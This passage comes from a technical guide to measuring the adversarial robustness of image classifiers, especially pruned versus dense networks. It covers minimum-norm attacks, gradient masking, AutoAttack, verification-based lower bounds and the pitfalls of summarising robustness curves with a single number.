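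For L2, about three quarters of the passes went to two attacks, PDGD and ALMA. Both weigh perturbation size against misclassification, as Carlini and Wagner's attack does, but they adjust the weight during a single run instead of restarting for each value. DDN and FMN were also in the L2 pool but received no passes. This is limited evidence against them, because the procedure favors attacks that find perturbations the others miss. A good attack adds little if a slightly better one already finds the same perturbations.

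On this evidence, sigma-zero is the natural first choice for L0 and APGD-min for L1. APGD-min and FMN are a good pair for L-infinity. PDGD or ALMA is a sensible start for L2, and DDN or FMN will do when there is only enough compute for a few dozen steps per image. The pool did not include DeepFool, FAB or the penalty method. DeepFool is still useful for a rough first look at a large test set, as long as its distances are not taken as close estimates of the minimum.

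## How to tell whether a smaller perturbation was missed

The size of any adversarial perturbation that an attack finds is an upper bound on the minimum distance. The true minimum may be smaller by an unknown amount, which can vary from one network to another. Suppose a dense network and its pruned copy both have a minimum distance of 0.50 at some image. If the attack overshoots by 2% on the dense network and by 12% on the pruned one, the measured distances are 0.51 and 0.56. The pruned network then appears about 10% more robust at that image, although the two minimum distances are equal.

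An equal percentage overshoot on both networks would cancel in the ratio, but testing more images doesn't remove the error from an unequal one, because the errors are all overestimates and don't average out. Overshoots of this size are common. On one of the CIFAR-10 networks in Pintor and colleagues' comparison, the largest median distance was 10% above the smallest.

### Why an attack stops too far away

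The most serious cause of a missed perturbation is gradient masking, in which the gradients around an image don't guide the attack to the adversarial examples nearby. The gradients may be zero or very noisy, or they may point towards a distant part of the decision boundary.

A saturated loss is one way to get zero gradients. Take two classes and let m be the logit gap. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the image is

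$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = -\frac{1}{1+e^{m}}\,\nabla_x m .$$

It points in the direction that closes the gap, but its length shrinks exponentially as the gap grows. At a gap of 5, the factor in front is 0.0067.

Multiplying all the logits by 100 leaves the minimum distance unchanged. In the toy linear classifier, the score goes from 1.0 to 100 and the length of the weight vector from 5 to 500, which still gives a distance of 0.2. But a gap of 5 between logits becomes 500, and e⁻⁵⁰⁰ is about 10⁻²¹⁷. Networks usually run on 32-bit numbers, which can't represent positive values smaller than about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer rounds the gradient to zero and the attack never leaves the original image.

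The problem starts well before that, at a gap of about 17, where the probability of the correct class rounds to exactly 1 and the correct class no longer contributes to the gradient. Only a tiny contribution from the rival class remains, and it may point in a different direction from the full gradient. An attack that uses only the gradient's direction is unaffected by the gradient's small size, but it fails if the direction is wrong.

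Croce and Hein found a failure of this kind in a published defence, a CIFAR-10 network trained without adversarial training. At an L-infinity budget of 8/255, PGD on the cross-entropy loss gave a robust accuracy of 90.2%. Dividing the logits by a million lowered this to 12.9%, and also using a larger step size lowered it to 2.5%. Their own attack, FAB, gave 0.3% on the original network. FAB divides each logit gap by the length of its gradient, so a constant factor cancels, and they prove that rescaling the logits doesn't change its output.

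This matters for pruning because both pruning and fine-tuning can change the scale of the logits. Long fine-tuning on cross-entropy, for example, tends to make a network more confident on its training images. If the pruned network ends up with larger logits than the dense one, an attack on the cross-entropy loss may work less well on it and make it look more robust. An easy test is to divide the logits of both networks by a few different constants, repeat the attack, and check that the measured distances stay the same.

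A badly chosen step size is another common source of error. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, ran PGD for 1,000 iterations with seven fixed step sizes on four adversarially trained networks. The loss usually levelled off after a few iterations, at a lower value than their adaptive method reached. A high iteration count is therefore weak evidence that an attack is strong. Too few iterations can still make a result inaccurate, especially with an attack such as FMN, which needs enough iterations to shrink its radius.

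Some failures are programming errors. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks and found five errors in the code, some of which kept attacks from finishing correctly. Different implementations of the same attack could also give significantly different results. Many implementations return the last image of the search instead of the best one, which is easy to overlook because the last image may also be adversarial. The dense and pruned networks should at least be attacked with the same implementation, and it should keep track of the smallest successful perturbation at every step.

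### Searching harder

All the checks in this group rely on the fact that a successful perturbation is valid however the attack found it. Extra searching can lower the smallest distance found but never raise it, so one can try any number of settings and keep the smallest result. This makes a comparison between two networks unfair only if one is searched harder than the other.

The easiest check is to increase the number of steps and restarts until the distances stop falling. In Croce and Hein's tests of FAB on MNIST and CIFAR-10, going from 10 to 100 restarts lowered average robust accuracy from 46.2% to 45.5% under L-infinity, from 36.4% to 35.6% under L2, and from 33.3% to 29.5% under L1. Ten restarts were nearly enough for L-infinity and L2 but clearly too few for L1. However, a stable result is only weak evidence that the search has succeeded, because an attack that is stuck with a zero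 gradient also gives stable results.

The next step is to run targeted attacks, each aimed at one chosen wrong class, though any misclassification along the way counts. This can correct the mistake in the earlier example, where FMN settled on the wrong rival class. Croce and Hein report that targeted FAB almost always did better than the ordinary version on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, but almost always did worse on MNIST, so it makes sense to run both.

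One can run several different attacks and keep the smallest perturbation found for each image. Suppose one attack finds distances of 0.30 and 0.60 on two images, and another finds 0.50 and 0.40. Both average 0.45, so the attacks look equally good and their results seem to agree, but each missed a smaller perturbation on one image. Keeping the smaller distance for each image lowers the average to 0.35. Choosing one attack for the whole test set by its average distance would miss this improvement.

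The most thorough check is to tune the attack separately for each network. Mura and colleagues did this for FMN under L-infinity in a procedure called HO-FMN. They made the loss, the optimiser and the step-size schedule interchangeable, which gave 12 configurations. For each configuration, they searched for the smallest median perturbation by trying 32 sets of numerical settings, such as the step size and momentum. They chose the first eight sets almost at random and the other 24 using a regression model fitted to the results so far. They tuned on one set of images and ran the final attack on another.

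They tested the method on 12 robust networks, nine for CIFAR-10 and three for ImageNet. The best tuned version of FMN lowered robust accuracy at the usual budget by 1.9 to 3.9 percentage points compared with FMN's default settings. It also beat the better of two versions of APGD on ten of the 12 networks. The best settings differed between networks, but one combination (plain gradient descent, a cosine schedule and a loss that does not depend on the scale of the logits) was among the top three for all nine CIFAR-10 networks.

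A difference of two to four points is about as large as the effect one might attribute to pruning. An attack tuned on the dense network and reused with the same settings on the pruned one will probably be stronger on the dense network, making the pruned network look more robust than it is. The attack needs to be tuned separately on each network, with the same number of trials. In Mura and colleagues' setup, 32 trials of one configuration took about four and a half minutes, compared with 7.5 seconds for a single run.

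### AutoAttack as a cross-check

The usual test at a fixed budget is AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in 2020. It combines four attacks and has no settings for the user to choose:

- APGD on the cross-entropy loss.
- APGD on a rescaled logit gap, aimed at each of nine wrong classes in turn.
- FAB, also aimed at nine wrong classes.
- Square Attack, a random search that makes up to 5,000 attempts and uses only the network's outputs.

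An image counts towards robust accuracy only if all four attacks fail. Square Attack is included partly because it doesn't use gradients, so gradient masking can't make it fail in the same way.

APGD starts with a step size of twice the budget and reaches its first checkpoint after 22% of the iterations. At a checkpoint, it halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps increased the loss, or if the step size didn't change at the previous checkpoint and the best loss hasn't improved since.

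The rescaled gap, called the difference of logits ratio, is

$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{j\neq y} z_j}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}},$$

where $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest logits. With logits of 8, 3 and 1 and the first class correct, the ratio is −5/7. It is still −5/7 if all the logits are a hundred times larger, so this loss avoids the saturation problem.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 networks from 35 papers. In all but two cases it found a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 networks the difference was more than 10%. They present AutoAttack as a minimum test, not as the strongest possible attack. Following the same reasoning, the RobustBench leaderboard lists each defence's AutoAttack result next to the lowest accuracy any known attack has reached, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically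 Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022).

AutoAttack can check the distances measured by a minimum-norm attack, although it reports only robust accuracy at a fixed budget. For example, one can run it at a budget of 0.45 on all the images with a measured distance above 0.45. If it succeeds on an image, the minimum-norm attack missed a smaller perturbation. If the pruned network has many more of these images than the dense one, the comparison of distances is unreliable.

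A fixed-budget attack can also measure distance through a binary search over the budget. Mura and colleagues did this with APGD for each image, starting from an interval of 0 to 32/255. If the attack succeeded at the midpoint, they continued in the lower half, and otherwise in the upper half. After five runs, the median distance was 0.054, compared with 0.053 for tuned FMN, and the search took about four times as long. Five halvings narrow the interval to 1/255, or about 0.004, so the two results agree to within the search's precision.

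### Scoring an attack against a pool

None of these checks measures how far an attack's result is from the minimum. The minimum is unknown, but one can estimate it for each image by running many attacks and taking the smallest perturbation that any of them finds. Each attack can then be scored against this estimate. Cinà and colleagues proposed such a score, which Scionis and colleagues call the Attack Optimality Index.

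It uses the area under the robustness curve. Let $\rho_a(\varepsilon)$ be the robust accuracy that attack a finds at budget ε, and let $\rho_*(\varepsilon)$ be the curve from the pool's smallest perturbations. Let ε₀ be the budget at which the pool's curve reaches zero. The area and the index are

$$A_a = \int_0^{\varepsilon_0} \rho_a(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon, \qquad \mathrm{AOI}_a = \frac{\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_0 - A_a}{\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_0 - A_*},$$

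where ρ(0) is ordinary test accuracy. A stronger attack has a smaller area. The index is 1 if the attack matches the pool on the whole curve, and 0 if it finds nothing up to ε₀.

If the pool finds the minimum distances of the two toy images exactly, at 0.16 and 0.20, then ε₀ is 0.20, the box ρ(0)ε₀ has area 0.20, and the area under the pool's curve is the average distance, 0.18. An attack that finds 0.17 and 0.26 has an area of 0.185, because the integral stops at 0.20. Its index is 0.015/0.020, or 75%. The overshoot from 0.20 to 0.26 on the second image does not lower the index, because the range ends at that image's minimum distance.

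An attack with a high index can also have an error large enough to affect a comparison. Suppose a network has 90% test accuracy, the pool's curve reaches zero at 2.0, and the area under it is 0.5. The box then has an area of 1.8, which is 1.3 more than the pool's. With an index of 99%, the attack's area can exceed the pool's by 1% of that difference, or 0.013, which is 2.6% of the average distance. The index is useful for choosing attacks, but the average distances measured for two networks, each with an index of 99%, could still differ by a few per cent because of attack error alone.

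Cinà and colleagues gave every attack the same limit on forward and backward passes so that the scores would be comparable. Their software wraps the network, counts the passes, halts the attack at the limit and keeps the best adversarial image found by then. They then averaged the index over several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, so that an attack that suits only one network would not rank first. Across more than 800 configurations, only a few attacks outperformed all the others.

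In July 2026, Scionis and colleagues used the index to build the attack ensembles mentioned earlier. Their pool had seven minimum-norm attacks. Each attack also had targeted runs at the nine most likely wrong classes and, where it supported them, five random restarts. A single run could use up to 1,000 passes. Besides the ensembles with 12,000 passes per image, they built smaller ones with 4,000 and 8,000. They tested all the ensembles on 13 networks they had not used to build them. The larger ensembles extend the smaller ones, so one can start with 4,000 passes and add more later.

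The table compares the ensembles with AutoAttack on the 13 test networks. The AutoAttack averages come from the individual results that Scionis and colleagues report. The last two columns give the number of networks on which the 12,000-pass ensemble was at least as strong as AutoAttack.

| Norm | Mean index, AutoAttack | Mean index, 4,000 passes | Mean index, 12,000 passes | At least as strong, whole curve | At least as strong, reference budget |
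|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 97.8% | 97.8% | 98.9% | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 |
| L2 | 97.1% | 98.8% | 99.6% | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 |
| L-infinity | 99.2% | 99.3% | 99.6% | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 |

The ensemble's advantage over AutoAttack is clearest under L2, where it reduced robust accuracy at the reference budget by 1.5 points more on average. On one ImageNet network, robust accuracy was 15.5% under the ensemble and 20.3% under AutoAttack. Under L-infinity, AutoAttack was slightly stronger at the reference budget, by 0.2 points on average. The comparison over whole curves is less direct because AutoAttack doesn't produce a curve, so Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten budgets and drew straight lines between the results.

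AutoAttack's computation also varies with the network, because it can stop attacking an image once one of its attacks succeeds. At the reference budget, it used between 192 and 7,006 passes per image on the test networks. If testing at one budget is enough, AutoAttack needs relatively little computation for fragile networks, such as many ordinarily trained and pruned ones.

A more important limitation than these differences is that the index measures only how far an attack is from the best one in the pool, so if every attack fails in the same way, they all score well. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that their pool contains only gradient-based attacks and doesn't faithfully test networks that obscure their gradients. All 30 of their networks were robust models. A pruned network with ordinary training may behave differently, so it is worth adding a gradient-free attack.

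Scionis and colleagues also suggest a shortcut for comparing two networks. If the new network's curve after 4,000 passes already lies below the old network's curve after 12,000, the new network can be rejected, because more searching can only lower its curve. This reasoning is correct for the new network, but the old network's curve is also an upper bound, and a stronger attack might lower it by more than it lowers the new network's. Settling the order requires a lower bound on the old network's curve.

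### Bounding the distance from below

A lower bound requires a proof that no perturbation below a certain size changes the answer. For ReLU networks, one can write the whole question as an optimisation problem and solve it exactly. The only difficulty is the ReLU itself, a = max(0, z). If z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, a variable b that can only be 0 or 1 captures the two cases:

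$$a \ge 0, \qquad a \ge z, \qquad a \le u\,b, \qquad a \le z - l\,(1-b).$$

With b = 1 these conditions force a = z, and with b = 0 they force a = 0. Everything else in the network is linear, so a mixed-integer programming solver can minimise the size of the perturbation. A completed run gives the minimum distance, and a run that stops early can still provide a proven lower bound on it.

Marabou, an open-source verifier, works on the same problem with methods from automated reasoning. It handles the linear part with a version of the simplex method and, when necessary, splits the problem into cases where a unit is on or off. Such a verifier usually checks whether any adversarial example exists within a given budget, so finding the smallest distance requires repeating the check with different budgets.

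A binary search with a verifier can narrow the range in which the smallest adversarial perturbation lies. Suppose an attack has found a perturbation of size 0.51 on the dense network. The verifier starts at half that size, 0.255, and proves that no adversarial example exists within that distance. It does the same at 0.383, then runs out of time at 0.446. Between those two sizes, it gets a proof at 0.414, a time-out at 0.430 and a proof at 0.422. The minimum distance is therefore between 0.42 and 0.51. The upper bound stays at 0.51 because a time-out neither finds an adversarial example nor rules one out. If the verifier had found one at 0.446, the upper bound would have dropped.

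Faster methods are approximate. They replace each ReLU with simple bounds on its output and pass these through the network layer by layer. If the correct class still has the highest logit in the worst case the bounds allow, there is no adversarial example within the perturbation size tested. Otherwise, there may or may not be one. For example, suppose a network has one input x, currently 0, and a logit gap of 1 + ReLU(x) − ReLU(x). The gap is always 1, so no perturbation can change the answer. But for perturbations of size up to ε, a method that tracks only the range of each unit treats the two ReLU outputs as independent numbers between 0 and ε. Its lower bound on the gap is therefore 1 − ε, and it can prove robustness only for ε below 1. In a deep network, this error builds up from layer to layer, and the certified lower bound may be far below the minimum distance.

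CLEVER, a score from 2018, estimates a lower bound on the minimum distance but doesn't prove it. If the logit gap can fall by at most L per unit of perturbation anywhere in a region around the image, then no perturbation in that region smaller than the gap divided by L can succeed. CLEVER estimates L by sampling gradients at random points and using extreme value statistics to extrapolate from the largest ones. If the samples miss a small steep area, the estimate of L is too low and the estimated bound is too high, possibly higher than the minimum distance. Gradient masking can produce such steep areas surrounded by flat ones. A CLEVER score therefore can't serve as the lower end of an interval.

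Exact methods remain limited to small networks or favourable cases. In *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verification of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) run their main exact experiments on an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 64 and 32 units, or about 53,000 parameters. They designed their method for specialised optimisation hardware, so its limits don't represent those of the whole field. They prove that for one hidden layer the number of iterations grows at most as a power of the number of units, but the exponent is one more than twice the number of inputs, or 1,569 for a 784-pixel digit.

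General-purpose verifiers that combine fast bounds with case splitting can handle larger networks, particularly when the budget is small or the network was trained to make proofs easier. A small budget helps because most units then stay on or stay off for every allowed perturbation and need no splitting. Li and colleagues cite a 2025 example, GenBaB, which covers activations other than ReLU. But for the large, ordinarily trained networks that people usually prune, computing an exact minimum distance for every test image is still unrealistic.

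The solver can finish on a small dense network and a pruned copy of it, so it can be used there to check whether the attack overshoots more after pruning. The result may not carry over to larger networks, but unequal overshoot in the small pair would be a good reason to distrust the comparison in a larger pair. The exact distances from these small networks are also useful for studying how distances vary between images, as the next section shows.

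When the minimum distance can't be computed exactly, it should be reported as an interval for each network. Suppose the search above gives 0.42 to 0.51 for the dense network, and the same procedure gives 0.40 to 0.56 for the pruned one. The pruned network's minimum distance could be anywhere from 22% smaller to 33% larger than the dense network's, so the intervals don't show which is more robust, even though the pruned network has the larger measured distance. A lower bound above 0.51 for the pruned network would show that pruning increased the minimum distance, and a successful attack on it at a distance below 0.42 would show that pruning reduced it. In the example at the start, both minimum distances are 0.50, so neither result is possible, and more computation can only narrow the intervals.

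## Summarising the distances over a test set, and what one number hides

Measuring a dense network and its pruned copy on 1,000 test images gives 2,000 distances, which researchers usually reduce to one number per network. Which network looks more robust can depend on the summary statistic they choose, even when every distance is exact.

### Five images and two networks

Take a test set of five images that both networks classify correctly, with these minimum distances:

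| Network | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Image 5 | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Pruned | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

The pruned network has the larger mean distance, and the medians are equal. But an adversary with a budget of 0.3 can fool the pruned network on two images and the dense network on none, so robust accuracy is 60% for the pruned network and 100% for the dense one. At a budget of 0.9, it is 40% for the pruned network and 0% for the dense one. The pruned network is therefore weaker against small attacks, which are usually the main concern because they are the hardest to notice.

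In the mean, a gain at any image offsets an equal loss at any other. Pruning reduced the distance by 0.3 at each of the first two images and increased it by 0.3 and 0.8 at the last two, so the mean rose by 0.1. The median depends only on the middle value, so it would still be 0.6 if the pruned network misclassified images 1 and 2 without any perturbation.

The robustness curve gives the percentiles of the distances. The median is the budget at which robust accuracy falls to 50%, and the 10th percentile is the budget at which it falls to 90%. A low percentile describes the images that are easiest to attack, which have little influence on the mean. But if a network gets 12% of the test images wrong, its 10th percentile is zero, however far the other 88% are from the decision boundary. A low percentile also depends on few images, about five for the 5th percentile of a hundred.

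The relative average that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues reported in 2015 divides each distance by the L2 length of its image:

$$\hat\rho = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{d_2(x_i)}{\|x_i\|_2}.$$

Dividing each distance by the length of its image cancels the units, so it doesn't matter whether pixels run from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 255. It also gives more weight to dark images, because their lengths are small. Suppose the dense network has a distance of 0.4 at a dark image of length 4 and 0.8 at a bright image of length 16, and pruning changes these to 0.2 and 1.2. The plain mean rises from 0.6 to 0.7, while the relative mean falls from 0.075 to 0.0625. There is no obvious reason why dark images should count for more, so it is best to report the relative mean alongside the plain one.

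The full curve keeps all the distances, but even the curve drops one piece of information, namely which distance belongs to which image. If pruning had turned the dense network's distances into 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, the two curves would be identical although four of the five images had changed. (Some papers, including *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, plot the share of inputs that fail, which is the same curve upside down.)

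### The area under the curve is the mean distance

The area under a robustness curve always equals the mean distance. Write $\mathbb{1}[d_i > \varepsilon]$ for the quantity that is 1 if image i survives budget ε and 0 if it doesn't. Then

$$\int_0^\infty \rho(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\int_0^\infty \mathbb{1}[d_i > \varepsilon]\,d\varepsilon = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i ,$$

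because the indicator for image i equals 1 from zero up to $d_i$ and 0 from there on, so its integral is $d_i$. An image that the network already misclassifies has distance zero and adds nothing to either side. One can picture each image as a horizontal strip of height 1/n and length $d_i$, with the longest strips at the bottom of the stack. The curve is the right-hand edge of the stack.

In the five-image example, the dense curve is higher between budgets of 0.1 and 0.5, where the area between the curves is 0.12. The pruned curve is higher between 0.7 and 1.6, where the area is 0.22. The difference between these areas, 0.10, equals the difference between the means. More than half of the pruned network's advantage comes from budgets above 1.0, where only one image survives.

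Stopping the integral at a budget B limits the influence of such images. By the same proof, the integral then equals the mean of min($d_i$, B), so no image can contribute more than B. With B = 0.8, the dense network scores 0.6 and the pruned one 0.5. The order reverses once B passes 1.1. A cap makes sense when perturbations larger than B would visibly change the picture, but the chosen value can determine which network scores higher.

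Without a cap, the mean can be infinite. If a classifier gives every input the same label, no perturbation can change that label, so its distance is infinite at every image of the class it names and zero at all the others. In *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) prove a similar result for the average certified radius, a related measure that researchers in randomized smoothing have used for years.

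Randomized smoothing uses a base network to classify many copies of an image, each with added Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, and returns the most common answer. If a share $p_A$ of the noisy copies gets that answer, no perturbation with an L2 length below $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ can change it, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The average certified radius is the mean of this length over the test set, with misclassified images counted as zero.

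The radius grows very steeply as $p_A$ approaches 1. Raising $p_A$ from 0.99 to 0.999 on an easy image adds about as much to the mean as raising it from zero to 0.76 on a hard one. Sun and colleagues tested whether this had shaped the training methods researchers developed. They changed ordinary training on noisy images to drop the hard images, sample the easy ones more often and search for the noise most likely to cause an error on those easy images. The table shows their CIFAR-10 results for σ = 0.5, next to those of ordinary noisy training and the best earlier method, CAT-RS.

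| Training | Average certified radius | Certified accuracy at radius 0 | at 0.25 | at 0.5 | at 1.0 | at 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy images only | 0.562 | 68.7% | 57.6% | 45.7% | 23.7% | 9.4% |
| CAT-RS | 0.757 | 62.3% | 56.8% | 50.5% | 38.5% | 27.1% |
| Emphasis on easy images | 0.760 | 59.3% | 54.8% | 49.6% | 38.9% | 29.0% |

The method designed to neglect hard images has the highest mean and the lowest accuracy at the two smallest radii. The earlier methods show a milder version of the same pattern. Sun and colleagues also surveyed publications from 2020 to 2024 and found ten that customised the base model and claimed the best results so far. Seven of these based the claim on the average alone, without an improvement at every radius.

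The stretching of values for easy images is specific to smoothing, because distances found by an attack don't pass through the function $\Phi^{-1}$. But the mean of those distances can also rise while the most vulnerable images become more vulnerable. Pruning followed by fine-tuning could cause this unintentionally, for example if fine-tuning moves the boundary away from typical images and leaves unusual ones close to it.

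### What verified distances look like

Attack error complicates any study of how distances vary over a test set. Bosman, Berger and colleagues, in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification* (2025), largely avoided it by computing the distances with a verifier. They used 12 fully connected ReLU networks that researchers often use to test verifiers, all given ordinary training on MNIST, and the first 100 images from each of the training and test sets. For each correctly classified image, they searched a grid with steps of 0.002 for the largest L-infinity budget that the verifier could prove safe.

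The search runs two verification queries at once, at budgets that divide the remaining range into three. If the smaller budget is unsafe, the query at the larger one is no longer needed, and if the larger budget is safe, the query at the smaller one isn't needed. This took about 3.5 hours of processor time per image. Of 2,301 searches, 61 left a gap wider than the grid step because queries in between ran out of time or memory.

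The results include two networks whose curves cross. On training images, a network called net withstood every perturbation up to 0.012 on all the images it classified correctly, while relu_4_1024 did so on 93%. For perturbations up to 0.04, the figures were 49% for net and 66% for relu_4_1024. The mean distance was 0.042 for net and 0.073 for relu_4_1024, and the smallest distances were 0.013 and 0.005 respectively. Comparing only the means would favour relu_4_1024, even though net is more robust to the smallest perturbations.

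The smallest distance is too unstable to replace the mean. Among the 12 networks, net_256x4 had the joint-lowest smallest distance on training images (0.001) but the highest on test images (0.011). The full distributions were much more stable, and Bosman and colleagues found no significant difference between training and test images for any network.

For 11 of the networks, the distances were consistent with a log-normal distribution, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. The evidence is fairly weak because it comes from a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which would miss moderate departures from that shape with only about 100 images. The test measures the largest vertical gap between the observed cumulative curve and the theoretical one. When Bosman and colleagues took 400 further images for five of the networks, the test no longer supported the log-normal shape. They attribute this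 to the test being too strict with large samples of values on a grid. But a larger sample also makes real departures easier to detect, so it is better to treat the log-normal shape as an approximation.

If the approximation holds, it has two useful consequences. A log-normal distribution has a long right tail, so its mean is larger than its median, by a factor of $\sqrt{1+(s/m)^2}$ where m is the mean and s the standard deviation. For one of the networks, with a mean of 0.072 and a standard deviation of 0.038, that is a factor of 1.13. The other consequence concerns crossings. With μ and τ for the mean and standard deviation of the log-distances, robust accuracy among correctly classified images is

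$$\rho(\varepsilon) = 1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln\varepsilon-\mu}{\tau}\right).$$

Two log-normal curves with different spreads cross exactly once, because they meet where $(\ln\varepsilon-\mu_1)/\tau_1 = (\ln\varepsilon-\mu_2)/\tau_2$, which is linear in ln ε and has one solution when τ₁ and τ₂ differ. The crossing has no practical effect if it falls where nearly every image survives or nearly none does. Otherwise, which network is more robust depends on the budget. A pruned network whose log-distances are more spread out than the dense network's is weaker at small enough budgets, whatever their mean.

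Bosman and colleagues tested whether images close to the boundary in one network tend to be close in another. For every pair of networks, they compared how the images ranked by distance. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, averaged 0.55 on training images (range 0.18 to 0.82) and 0.39 on test images (range 0.13 to 0.72). So two networks with similar curves can be vulnerable on quite different images. Networks with similar architectures tended to agree more. A pruned copy starts from the dense network's own weights, so one would expect closer agreement, but these results, from 12 separately trained networks, don't measure how close.

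Adversarial training increased the mean distance on test images for relu_4_1024 from 0.073 after ordinary training to 0.223 after training on single-step attacks and 0.290 after training on PGD attacks. These means leave out misclassified images. The network trained on single-step attacks classified all 100 test images correctly, while the PGD-trained network classified only 77 correctly. If misclassified images count as zero distance, the PGD-trained network's mean falls to 0.77 × 0.290 = 0.223, and its 30% lead disappears.

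Bosman and colleagues conclude that most adversarially trained networks don't have log-normal distances, but their results are mixed. On test images, eight of the 20 adversarially trained networks passed the test for log-normality and nine failed. The test couldn't be applied to the other three because they had images with a proven distance of zero. For traffic signs, one ordinarily trained network failed while both of its adversarially trained versions passed. Many of the larger networks also had wide gaps between the proven lower bound and the smallest successful perturbation, in some cases on every image. For these networks, the distribution of lower bounds may reflect where the verifier ran out of time as much as where the decision boundary lies. The results for fully connected MNIST networks are the most reliable, with an average gap of about 0.003. Neither version of relu_4_1024 passed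 on test images, nor did the versions of the other fully connected MNIST network.

### Crossing curves and the case for one ranking

The ranking of networks built to resist attacks also often changes with the budget. In 2020, *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* compared four kinds of robust training on small CIFAR-10 networks, using PGD attacks under L-infinity. The adversarially trained network had the highest robust accuracy of the four at a budget of 1/255 (62%) and the lowest at 8/255 (8%). A network trained with provable bounds went from 57% to 27%, the highest of the four at the larger budget. Papers of the time commonly used budgets throughout this range, but 12 of 22 papers on adversarial robustness at three recent conferences gave results for only one budget.

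The same 2020 comparison found a sign that training can fit a network to the budget used in its evaluation. For two networks trained to withstand L-infinity perturbations of 0.1, on MNIST and on a similar set of clothing images, the slope of the curve changed at about 0.1. Training may have pushed the boundary only just past 0.1, which can't be seen from robust accuracy at that budget without the rest of the curve.

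The rank changes that Scionis and colleagues found among public robust networks show the same instability, although counting how many places a network moves can exaggerate the differences. At the usual L2 budget of 0.5, three of the CIFAR-10 networks had robust accuracies of 70.1%, 70.3% and 70.4%, so the highest and lowest differed by three images out of 1,000.

But two networks can be far apart in robust accuracy at the usual budget and still change order at larger ones. Under L2, a network trained on L-infinity attacks had 70.3% robust accuracy at the usual budget, and one trained on L1, L2 and L-infinity attacks together had 58.9%, but the second overtakes the first at larger budgets. On ImageNet under L-infinity, a pair with 54.1% and 45.3% at the usual budget also changes order at larger budgets. No other L-infinity pair was observed to cross beyond the usual budget, so such crossings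 appear to be rarer under that norm.

Scionis and colleagues propose the Defense Optimality Index to rank networks without choosing a budget. For each image, they take the largest distance that any network in the pool achieves. These distances describe an imaginary network that is as robust as the best real one at every image. A network's index is the area under its curve divided by the area under the imaginary network's curve. Both areas extend to the budget at which the imaginary network's curve reaches zero.

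No real network has a distance beyond that budget, so the integral cuts nothing off and the area equals the mean distance. The index is therefore

$$\mathrm{DOI}(f) = \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i d_i(f)}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \max_g d_i(g)},$$

where g runs over the pool. In the five-image example, the largest distances are 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 1.0 and 1.6, with a mean of 0.82. The dense network scores 0.6/0.82 = 73% and the pruned one 0.7/0.82 = 85%.

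The denominator is the same for every network, so the index ranks networks in the same order as their mean distances. Adding a stronger network to the pool can lower the other networks' scores but can't change their order. The index also has the same weakness as the mean. The two CIFAR-10 networks whose L2 curves cross score 59.5% and 60.4%, and the higher score belongs to the network that is 11 points behind at the usual budget. Its mean distance is only 1.5% larger, and another sample of 1,000 images might well reverse the order.

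There is still a case for a single ranking number. A public leaderboard has to rank its entries, and the mean distance uses the whole curve, whereas robust accuracy at 8/255 uses one point of it. A developer can't raise the mean by tuning a network to one budget. In six of the eight combinations of norm and data set, the ranking also stayed the same when the attacks were strengthened from 4,000 to 12,000 passes per image. Scionis and colleagues don't present the area as a replacement for the curve. They note that it doesn't show whether a network is stronger at small or at large perturbations, and they advise choosing between two defences by considering which part of the curve matters for the intended use.

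That advice fits pruning well. A single number saves a lot of work when there are 30 networks to sort, but the curves for one dense network and a few pruned copies fit on a single plot, and the minimum-norm attack has already produced the distances needed to draw them. The mean is a useful addition to the plot, but if the curves cross, it is a poor basis for deciding which network is more robust.

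Sun and colleagues suggest a stricter rule for smoothed classifiers, under which one model counts as better across different test settings only if, for every level of $p_A$ from 0.5 up, a larger share of its images reaches that level. The equivalent rule for distances requires one network's curve to lie on or above the other's at every budget. The mean, the median and every other percentile then give the same order, and no weighting of budgets can reverse it. If the curves cross, one network is more robust below a certain budget and the other above it.

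### What the distance itself leaves out

All these summaries depend on the norm. In the 2026 rankings by Scionis and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 network trained on L1 attacks ranked first under L1, third under L0 and L2, and 16th of 20 under L-infinity. Two networks with the same architecture differed mainly in whether they were trained on L2 or L-infinity attacks. The L2-trained network ranked first under L2 and 12th under L-infinity, while the L-infinity-trained network ranked 13th under L2 and ninth under L-infinity. The ImageNet rankings agreed more closely between norms, perhaps because all ten networks were trained on L-infinity attacks.

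Whether two curves cross can depend on the norm. For a linear classifier without pixel limits, every distance is a score divided by the dual norm of the weights, so changing the norm multiplies all the distances by one constant without changing the curve's shape. This constant differs between classifiers, so two curves that cross under L2 may not cross under L-infinity, as *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* points out.

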